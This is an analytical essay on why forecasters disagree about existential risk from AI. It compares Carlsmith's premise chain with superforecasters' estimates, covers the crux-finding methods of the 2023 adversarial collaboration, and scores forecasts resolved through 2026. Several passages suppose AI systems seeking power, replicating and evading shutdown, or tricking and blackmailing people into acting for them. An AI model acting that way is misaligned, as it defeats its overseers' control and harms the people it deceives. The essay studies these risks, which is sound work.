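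Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about whether people could recover from a very bad accident caused by AI, and only slightly about whether one will happen. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that such accidents would grow until humanity lost control for good, and the superforecasters gave a 5% chance.

The sixth premise adds another factor of 2.4, but Carlsmith points out that it is largely a question of ethics. Forecasting skill is little help in answering it. Someone can expect AI to take over and still think the result might be fine. Aschenbrenner, for example, thought the values of such systems might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

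This breakdown also suggests why progress in AI may not bring the estimates closer together. If the first premise came true and nobody changed their other answers, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9% and the superforecasters' from 0.21% to 0.26%, so the ratio between them would grow from 25 to 30.

None of these numbers is precise. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy explained that it wanted rough probabilities for claims it had not defined exactly. Errors multiply just as disagreements do. Someone whose answers are all too high by a factor of 1.5 gets a product 11 times too high. If errors of that size go in random directions, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of just under three.

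### Whether long chains understate the risk

Several reviewers thought that breaking the risk into steps makes it look too small. One version of this complaint is called the "multiple-stage fallacy". As Carlsmith explains it, people may forget to assume the earlier premises when they judge a later one, overlook how the premises are connected, or avoid giving any premise a suitably extreme probability.

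The first two mistakes can matter a lot. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, each of six premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, and if it's easy, each has a 30% chance. Someone who judges each premise separately will give each one 60%, which multiplies to 4.7% for all six. But the correct probability that all six are true is 27%, the average of 53% (0.9⁶) and 0.07% (0.3⁶). A careful forecaster would give the second premise 75% if the first is true, because the first being true is evidence that safety is hard, and would give the third 84% if the first two are true.

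Reluctance to give extreme probabilities has a similar effect. A reviewer who never gives any premise more than 90% can't reach an overall probability above 53%, however worried they are.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65%, but his answers for the six premises multiply to only 44%. The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the premises. The superforecasters' gap doesn't prove that any of them made a mistake, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 60%, a second gives them 60% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. The medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the three forecasters' own products is 12%.

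Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure "much too low". Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs a long list of things to go right. Lifland has a similar worry about Carlsmith's premises, which describe how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how likely we are to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

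A concerned participant in the 2023 study, quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". The choice between them greatly changes the risk estimate. Six steps that each have an 80% chance give a 26% risk if all six are needed for catastrophe, and a 74% risk if all six are needed for survival.

A consistent forecaster should get the same risk from either list, so it is useful to write both. Someone who gets a 26% chance of catastrophe from the first list and a 26% chance of survival from the second has left 48% unaccounted for, and needs to revise at least one of the estimates.

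The skeptics reply that catastrophe does require many steps. Three of them named this as their biggest disagreement with the other group. One described a complex causal chain in which every step would need "some of the worst possible outcomes". On this view, the low probability that comes from multiplying the steps together is correct, and people who estimate the risk directly overestimate it because a vivid story about disaster makes it easy to overlook how many things have to happen.

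One skeptic's forecasts illustrate how hard it is to tell who is right. The skeptic's direct forecast was 0.2%, but working through Carlsmith's questions gave about a hundredth of that, or 0.002%. The skeptic then lowered the direct forecast only to 0.1%, explaining that they had been hedging upward, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. Either the estimate from Carlsmith's questions was too low or the direct forecast was far too high, and the skeptic seems to have trusted the direct forecast more.

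Multiplying premises is probably better for finding a disagreement than for measuring the risk. A chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster. Lifland put the risk of any AI-related existential catastrophe at 35–40%, compared with 30% for the kind Carlsmith describes. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can lower an estimate by moving some dangers into another category. But these problems can't explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters' direct estimate, which doesn't depend on multiplying premises, was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's original figure.

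### Moving the deadline

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups in the 2023 study about the next thousand years. The question covered a wider set of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, it included AI cutting the human population by more than half, and AI making people very unhappy. "Very unhappy" meant that residents of the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7.)

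| When one of these outcomes happens | Median concerned participant | Median skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

If we subtract the last row from 100%, the concerned put the total risk at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. That is a gap of only 10 percentage points, or about 2 decibans. (The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median.)

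The two groups expect the danger at very different times. The concerned expect nearly all of it this century, and give a world that reaches 2100 safely only a 6–8% chance of a bad outcome in the following nine centuries. The skeptics put that chance several times higher, at between a quarter and a third.

Both groups were about 90% sure that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by then. But asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said never.

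In follow-up interviews and written comments, skeptics explained their centuries-long timelines by arguing that the last few percent of tasks may be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and some thought AI would run short of useful training data. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the median concerned participant. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up its own development, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it.

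One skeptic said their view of the risk "would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, so at least this person's low estimate depends heavily on the deadline.

The 40% and 30% are close mostly because they answer a different question, not because the groups had moved toward each other. The skeptics' 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes was still higher than the answers of more than three-quarters of the concerned participants. Nobody has a track record on thousand-year forecasts either. But the result does rule out one explanation of the gap, that the skeptics think AI is basically harmless. They think there is more time, and that disagreement matters for policy because people could use two more centuries to learn from many smaller accidents first.

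The question about displacement is also hard to interpret. Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement would include humans who follow the advice of AIs that truly represent their interests, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Two people with the same picture of the future could give very different dates depending on whether they counted these cases.

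The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report also gave a higher risk for a later date. They put the risk by 2070 at 1%. Answering a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then, so these two answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200.

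### What counts as a catastrophe

The 2023 study's definition of existential catastrophe was strict. It required at least one of three things:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years, starting before 2100.
- The human population falls below one million and stays there for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

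The second condition means losing about 99% of today's world output, essentially forever. An AI seizing control of every government on Earth wouldn't count, as long as it kept a few million people alive and the economy running.

Asking only about extinction leaves out much of what worries people. Carlsmith's report is about humanity losing power, whether or not anyone dies, and it defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had views similar to the concerned group's but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 25% but extinction at 5% would look fairly moderate in this study and very alarmed in one that asked about takeover.

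The gap also changes when forecasters are asked about a less extreme outcome. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. This gap is larger than the one for existential catastrophe in percentage points (31 versus 20) but smaller in decibans (17 versus 23).

We can treat existential catastrophe as two steps, in which AI first kills most people and the survivors then fail to recover. Dividing each group's estimate for existential catastrophe by its estimate for mass death gives a rough probability for the second step, 12% for the skeptics and 63% for the concerned. The groups differ by a factor of 32 on the first step and about 5 on the second. In orders of magnitude, the first step accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and the second for about a third.

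The skeptics expected survivors because people live in remote places and hunting down every one of them would take great effort. One skeptic compared humans to cockroaches, which we kill in our homes but which no society has tried to eliminate entirely. The concerned answered that an AI wouldn't need to hate us to wipe us out. It might want the energy and materials we use, or might see us as a threat because we could build a rival.

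The same skeptic gave mass death by 2100 a 1.5% chance, partly because "caused by AI" had a broad definition. Mass death counted if it would not have happened without AI technology developed after 2022, so a pandemic or nuclear war in which AI played an essential part would qualify. The skeptic expected AI to be so widespread that almost any disaster short of an asteroid would involve it. Part of the skeptics' 1% may therefore have little to do with AI turning against people.

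The longer survey of outcomes by 2100 shows where the two groups differ most:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median concerned participant | Median skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction on purpose | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI cuts the population by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
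| Well-being below 4 out of 10, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Well-being from 4 to 8 out of 10 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |

The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about AI making life miserable. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% probability of bad outcomes before 2100 seems to come from futures like a global surveillance state, while most of the concerned group's 35% seems to come from extinction. The concerned group was also nearly three times as likely to expect a wonderful future. In a sense, the two groups disagree more about how much AI will change the world than about whether it is good or bad.

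### Base rates, theory and clusters of belief

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of the disagreement isn't really about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

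The disagreement can partly be described as one between base rates and theory. The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted arguments with many logical steps. One of them listed earlier fears that had seemed well reasoned but came to nothing, including overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. The concerned put more trust in theory and thought past frequencies were a poor guide to something so new.

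The concerned group also had a base rate, the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread across the world. So the groups disagreed partly about which past events AI most resembles, and no amount of data about those events can settle that.

Carlsmith, who shares much of the concern, calls the comparison with other species suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. People can also control much of how they build AI, while chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved.

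No one knows why people prefer one way of thinking to the other. Rosenberg and colleagues mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. The skeptics spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience. With only 22 participants, these explanations are little more than speculation.

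Field's survey found a similar divide between two clusters of AI experts. Those who thought of future AIs as tools without their own goals also tended to think that we could just switch them off and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to take those risks seriously. Academics' average agreement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs was 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.3 for safety researchers. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same fellowship.

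Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the concerned group's main arguments. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. Better explanations might persuade some people, but worried people are also more likely to study the subject in the first place. The skeptics in the 2023 study could explain these arguments and still weren't convinced.

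These clusters help explain why the gap gets so large. Someone who sees AI as a tool with an off switch will probably assign low probabilities to power-seeking, damage and disempowerment. If people's differences on each premise were unrelated, some would go in opposite directions and partly cancel out. But Lifland gave all six premises a higher probability than Aschenbrenner did.

The superforecasters didn't follow this pattern. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and less worried about the last three. If their medians for the first three had been as far below Carlsmith's estimates as they were above, the product of their medians would have been about a hundredth of Carlsmith's, instead of a twenty-fifth.

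## Searching for questions that would change minds

People who disagree about AI risk by 2100 might still agree on what to look for by 2030. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent much of its eight weeks searching for such cruxes, which are questions whose answers should change someone's estimate of the main risk. A good crux would let the skeptical and concerned participants learn from events, which mattered because they had learned so little from each other.

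### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Rosenberg and colleagues came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes together with their participants, some during video calls between the two groups of participants. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend around ten minutes on a "flash" forecast for each. This produced 33 questions. Participants spent about an hour on each of four more questions, three of which were close versions of flash questions.

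For each question, participants gave the chance of a yes, P(C), and their probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes, P(U | C). The C stands for the crux and the U for the "ultimate question". The researchers calculated each person's probability after a no from the rule that today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

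They discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because the numbers contradicted each other.

### Value of information

A useful crux needs an answer that would move you a long way and that you think has a reasonable chance of coming up. Value of information (VOI) combines the two:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C)‖P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so VOI is the improvement in log score that you expect from learning the answer.

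In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base ten, the two divergences are 0.00797 and 0.00267, so:

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

That number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the most that Alice could learn from any question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of how well AI models find cruxes, note that VOI also equals the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

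H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

The best possible question is whether the catastrophe happens, because its answer would reduce Alice's entropy to zero. No question can therefore be worth more to her than her current entropy, 0.217, and her crux is worth 2.1% of that.

This "percent of maximum" matters most for skeptics, who are already nearly certain of the answer and so have little left to learn. The maximum is only 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%, compared with 0.244 for a person at 25%, about 71 times as much.

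The correction also repairs a problem with the formula. The researchers wanted a change from 0.1% to 0.2% to count for more than one from 15% to 18%. It does in log-odds, but not in the divergence that the VOI formula uses:

| Size of the change | 0.1% to 0.2% | 15% to 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, in decibans | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Squared gap in probability | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (base ten) | 0.00017 | 0.0015 |
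| Divergence as a share of the person's maximum | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The divergence makes the second change nearly nine times as large as the first. The squared gap makes it 900 times as large, so the divergence discounts changes in small probabilities less. But only the last row gives the ranking the researchers intended, so the percentages are a better guide than raw VOI for comparing the two groups.

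### What each group wanted to know

Here are some of the results. Each number is a separate median, and the groups started from about 25% and 0.1%.

| Question (by 2030) | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Concerned: VOI, % of maximum | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes | Skeptics: VOI, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% | 0% |
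| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 0.43% | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
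| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% | 0.48% | 70% | 0.12% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0.10% | 0% |

Each group's best question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. These were other superforecasters for the skeptics and, for the concerned, researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would make no difference to them.

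Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating their peers' opinions as a sign that new evidence had turned up, which is a reasonable way to use other people's opinions. But the crux is disappointing because it doesn't tell us what evidence would persuade those peers.

The other top questions hardly overlapped either. Most of the concerned group's questions were about alignment. The skeptics cared more about lethal technology and AI seeking power in the real world, which makes sense for people who doubt that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

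Six questions, several of them on popular topics, had zero value for the median person in both groups. They included whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed, whether AI would become a more partisan issue, and whether US economic growth would speed up. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s.

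The concerned group's most valuable question, at 8.9% of the maximum, was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If it did, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. VOI measures only the size of a change, so a question can have a high VOI even if people would move in opposite directions.

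Individuals had better cruxes than their groups did. The median person's best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the skeptics. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 1%, the latter is roughly like a question with a 20% chance of a yes, where a yes would raise their estimate to 3.4% and a no would lower it to 0.4%. These figures are probably too high, because picking the best of 37 rough answers favors those whose errors make them look better.

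### Value of discrimination

A question can be very informative to both sides without bringing them together. To measure convergence, the researchers used value of discrimination (VOD), the expected fall in disagreement between two people. Write J for the symmetric divergence, which is the gap in probability times the gap in log-odds:

VOD = J now − [w × J if yes + (1 − w) × J if no]

The weight w is a compromise between the probabilities the two people assign to a yes answer, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux.

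In the study's example, another Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the chance of doom at 60% whether it comes or not. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. He puts the chance of doom at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without it, which comes to 1% overall.

J now = (0.60 − 0.01) × (0.18 + 2.00) ≈ 1.28

J with AGI = 0

J without AGI = (0.60 − 0.004) × (0.18 + 2.40) ≈ 1.53

Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the geometric mean is even odds and w is 50%. That gives:

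VOD = 1.28 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53) ≈ 0.52

Both 1.28 and 0.52 match the published figures, which confirms that the study's measure is the symmetric divergence with base-ten logarithms. The question would remove about 40% of the disagreement. Alice's estimate never changes, so the entire reduction comes from changes in Bob's.

In the example, Alice expects the disagreement to almost vanish, because she is nearly sure that AGI will arrive and Bob will come to agree with her. Bob expects it to grow from 1.28 to about 1.5, because he is nearly sure that AGI won't arrive. With its 50% weight, VOD averages these opposite expectations, which hides the difference between them.

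A crux can be convergent only if the two people disagree about how likely a yes is. If they agree on that chance, neither can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, so the average gap between them can't shrink, whether measured in percentage points or by symmetric divergence. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on AI models as forecasters, uses a prompt that describes a crux similarly, as a factual question on which disagreement between forecasters would lead to different probabilities.

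Good cruxes are hard to find when two camps expect much the same from the next few years. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term AI progress, and both groups in 2023 thought that AI would probably write long programs without bugs by 2030. A question like that can't be expected to bring their views closer, however important the answer is.

### The best convergent crux

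The strongest convergent crux that resolves by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting both its flash and longer versions, this crux was the best for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next best crux was best for seven.

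The median pair on this question were a skeptic and a concerned participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael:

| | Now | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap in decibans | 21.7 | 23.0 | 20.9 |
| Symmetric divergence (base ten) | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

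Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, for a combined weight of about 22%. The expected divergence falls by 5.35%, to 0.466.

The published report gives this as a drop in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. That seems to be a mistake, because it subtracts 5.35% from the gap in points, but that percentage applies to the divergence. Blake's and Yael's own forecasts give an expected gap of about 21.7 points, so the crux would narrow the gap by about one point, or about 0.4 decibans. By either calculation, more than nine-tenths of the disagreement would remain.

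Blake and Yael also wouldn't move toward each other. If the testers find these abilities, both become more worried, but Yael moves so much further that the gap widens. It narrows only if the testers find nothing, because Yael is then partly reassured. Whether we should expect it to narrow depends on whose probability of the testers finding the abilities we use. The average gap afterwards is 20.9 points using Blake's 15%, but still 22.7 using Yael's 31.5%.

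In some other pairs, a yes would bring the two participants closer together by making the skeptic more worried and reassuring the concerned participant that testers had caught the problem in time. Other concerned participants thought this reassurance would roughly cancel out the bad news about how soon dangerous AI would arrive.

The second-best convergent crux was whether the computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone thought this would be a bad sign, probably because it would suggest that AI was improving itself. The median concerned participant gave it about a 15% chance and the median skeptic 2%, so once again most of the expected convergence comes from the case where it doesn't happen and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

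### Questions that would drive them apart

The crux expected to widen the disagreement most was the concerned group's favorite, whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. In the median pair, the concerned participant would fall from 30% to 15% after a yes and rise to about 34% after a no. The skeptic, at one in a billion, wouldn't move either way. Because the skeptic thought a yes very unlikely, a no gets most of the weight when the pair's forecasts are combined, and the expected gap grows from 30 to about 33 percentage points.

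The only skeptic whose first estimate was as low as one in a billion had meant to type one in a million, but correcting this hardly changes the result. The important difference is that one person would react to these researchers and the other wouldn't. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a question is less likely to be a useful crux if its answer depends on the opinions of people from one "team".

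Disagreement about a question's answer is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. The question of whether growth would exceed 15% by 2070 was also divergent, even though the concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75% and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%.

### Red flags

Events that would be alarming but seem very unlikely, which the researchers call "red flags", get low VOI scores. If METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave this only a 1% chance. The estimate would rise to 1.3% after two AI disasters, the second worse than the first (0.25% chance), and to about 1% if an AI swung a democratic election on its own initiative (0.3% chance).

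Red flags may be more useful than high-VOI questions for anyone building a warning system. They would also bring the groups much closer in log-odds. If the tests came back positive, the medians would be 1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned, a gap of 15 decibans instead of 25. The eight weeks of debate narrowed the gap by only two decibans. In percentage points, positive tests would barely change the gap, from 24.9 to 24.

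The concerned group thought such a surprise much more likely than the skeptics did. The researchers used the concerned group's probability of a yes on each question to recalculate how much the skeptics would learn from it. The skeptics' median VOI for the METR question rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second in their ranking. If the concerned group is right about the next few years, the skeptics will change their minds far more than they expect to.

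Some developments would be "green flags" that lower estimates of the risk. If a theoretical solution to alignment became widely accepted, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%. Both groups gave this a 5% chance of happening, but the skeptics' median estimate wouldn't change if it did. Many skeptics distrust theoretical arguments for danger, so it isn't surprising that a theoretical argument for safety wouldn't reassure them.

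### Asking experts for warning signs

Perhaps there are better questions that the participants didn't think of. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and promised $1,000 to those whose interviews produced the most valuable questions.

Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, often one that could happen by 2030, that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Assuming it happened, they named another event for a later date, such as 2050, and then a third. The result is a "conditional tree", a diagram of events that each make the final outcome more or less likely.

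The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction risk. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Of the 13 interview questions compared, nine were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

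The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best popular question, about success in aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28%. Questions about concrete harm made up 20% of the interview set but only 7% of the platforms' questions, which focused more on how fast AI is advancing.

This is good evidence that careful interviews produce better questions than picking popular ones from forecasting platforms. But the popular questions were easy to beat, because people on those platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had designed these to predict extinction. McCaslin and colleagues also had only eight forecasters, who spent no more than a minute on some of their answers. The experts came from the researchers' and funders' networks. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10%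 and only one put it below 1%, so we can't tell whether experts and superforecasters valued different questions because of their skills or because of how worried they already were.

### Whether people know what would change their minds

All these scores depend on people predicting their own reactions, which they seem to do badly. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on what their risk estimate would be after two escalating AI disasters, their median answer was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, so they went from expecting the disasters to raise their estimate to expecting them to lower it. Even after an hour, one participant said 90% and another said 6%.

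In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" in which AI systems deprive many people of basic rights, for instance by freezing their assets for over a year. This surprised a reader of the study's summary, who expected such a scare to make governments act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that many of the same people had taken part in the 2023 study, where the concerned group thought disasters would lower the risk because governments would respond. The results may differ because the kind of disaster matters, but the difference may also be noise, since only four to six experts answered each question in the conditional trees study.

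The concerned group mostly didn't expect particular AI policies to change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the eight-week study because of how governments and the public were responding to AI.

People may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a technicality in a laboratory. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means, even if they would react the same way to the same event.

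With eleven people in each group, the rankings are shaky too. Rosenberg and colleagues tested them by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the real participants, with repeats allowed. The concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top almost every time. The skeptics' top question ranked above any given other question in about three-quarters of the draws, but much of the rest of their ranking was noise. Participants also changed their overall risk estimates during the study, according to notes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data files, so the same person could start from a different number on different questions.

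It would be better to measure how far beliefs move when a question is answered. Dai and colleagues did this for 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket, excluding sports, cryptocurrency and weather. AI models proposed cruxes that should resolve within a 30-day window, and the researchers compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after each answer. Even the three strongest of the eight models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. This suggests that informative questions are hard to find in general, and the 2023 participants had an especially difficult subject. The method also wouldn't work well for that subject, because nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction.

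The study also didn't measure the combined effect of several surprises. Ten independent cruxes that each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement would together remove about 40% of the original disagreement. But an AI that can evade shutdown can probably also write and deploy its own software, so the second discovery might add little to the first. Or two surprises at once might alarm the skeptics far more than either would alone.

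## Whether events since 2022 have narrowed the gap

Debate narrowed the gap by only about 2 decibans in the 2022 tournament, and by about the same amount in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Events might narrow it more. AI has since improved faster than either experts or superforecasters expected, and some of the questions they answered now have known outcomes. If the two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance, their estimates of the risk should be getting closer.

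### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored everyone's forecasts. The questions covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

The biggest surprises were about AI. Three questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results:

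| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the four ratios multiply to about 65, or 18 decibans in favor of the experts. That overstates the evidence, because a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. If one cause explains all four results, together they provide little more evidence than a single result, which is worth 3 to 6 decibans. The results are evidence about AI progress, not about extinction.

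Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

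So the experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field. If so, the AI experts' lead on the four AI questions was partly luck, and we should be slower to trust their forecasts for the rest of the century.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute notes that the formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes. Their success doesn't support the skeptics, since a formula that assumes no change would be right about human extinction at every point before it happened.

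The Institute then divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. This may only mean that we can't judge whose long-term forecasts to trust from 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities, so it doesn't show that both camps are equally right about extinction.

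More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nearly 10 decibans, but a no would favor the superforecasters by less than half a deciban.

### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

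The 2023 study is a more direct test, because its participants said in advance how various events would change their estimates. Nearly all of its crux questions have deadlines around 2030, but some already look met. The table gives each group's median risk estimate after a yes and after a no, from the report by Rosenberg and colleagues:

| Question (by 2030) | Status in December 2026 | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
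|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Looks met | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Arguably met | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | Close | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | No known case | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
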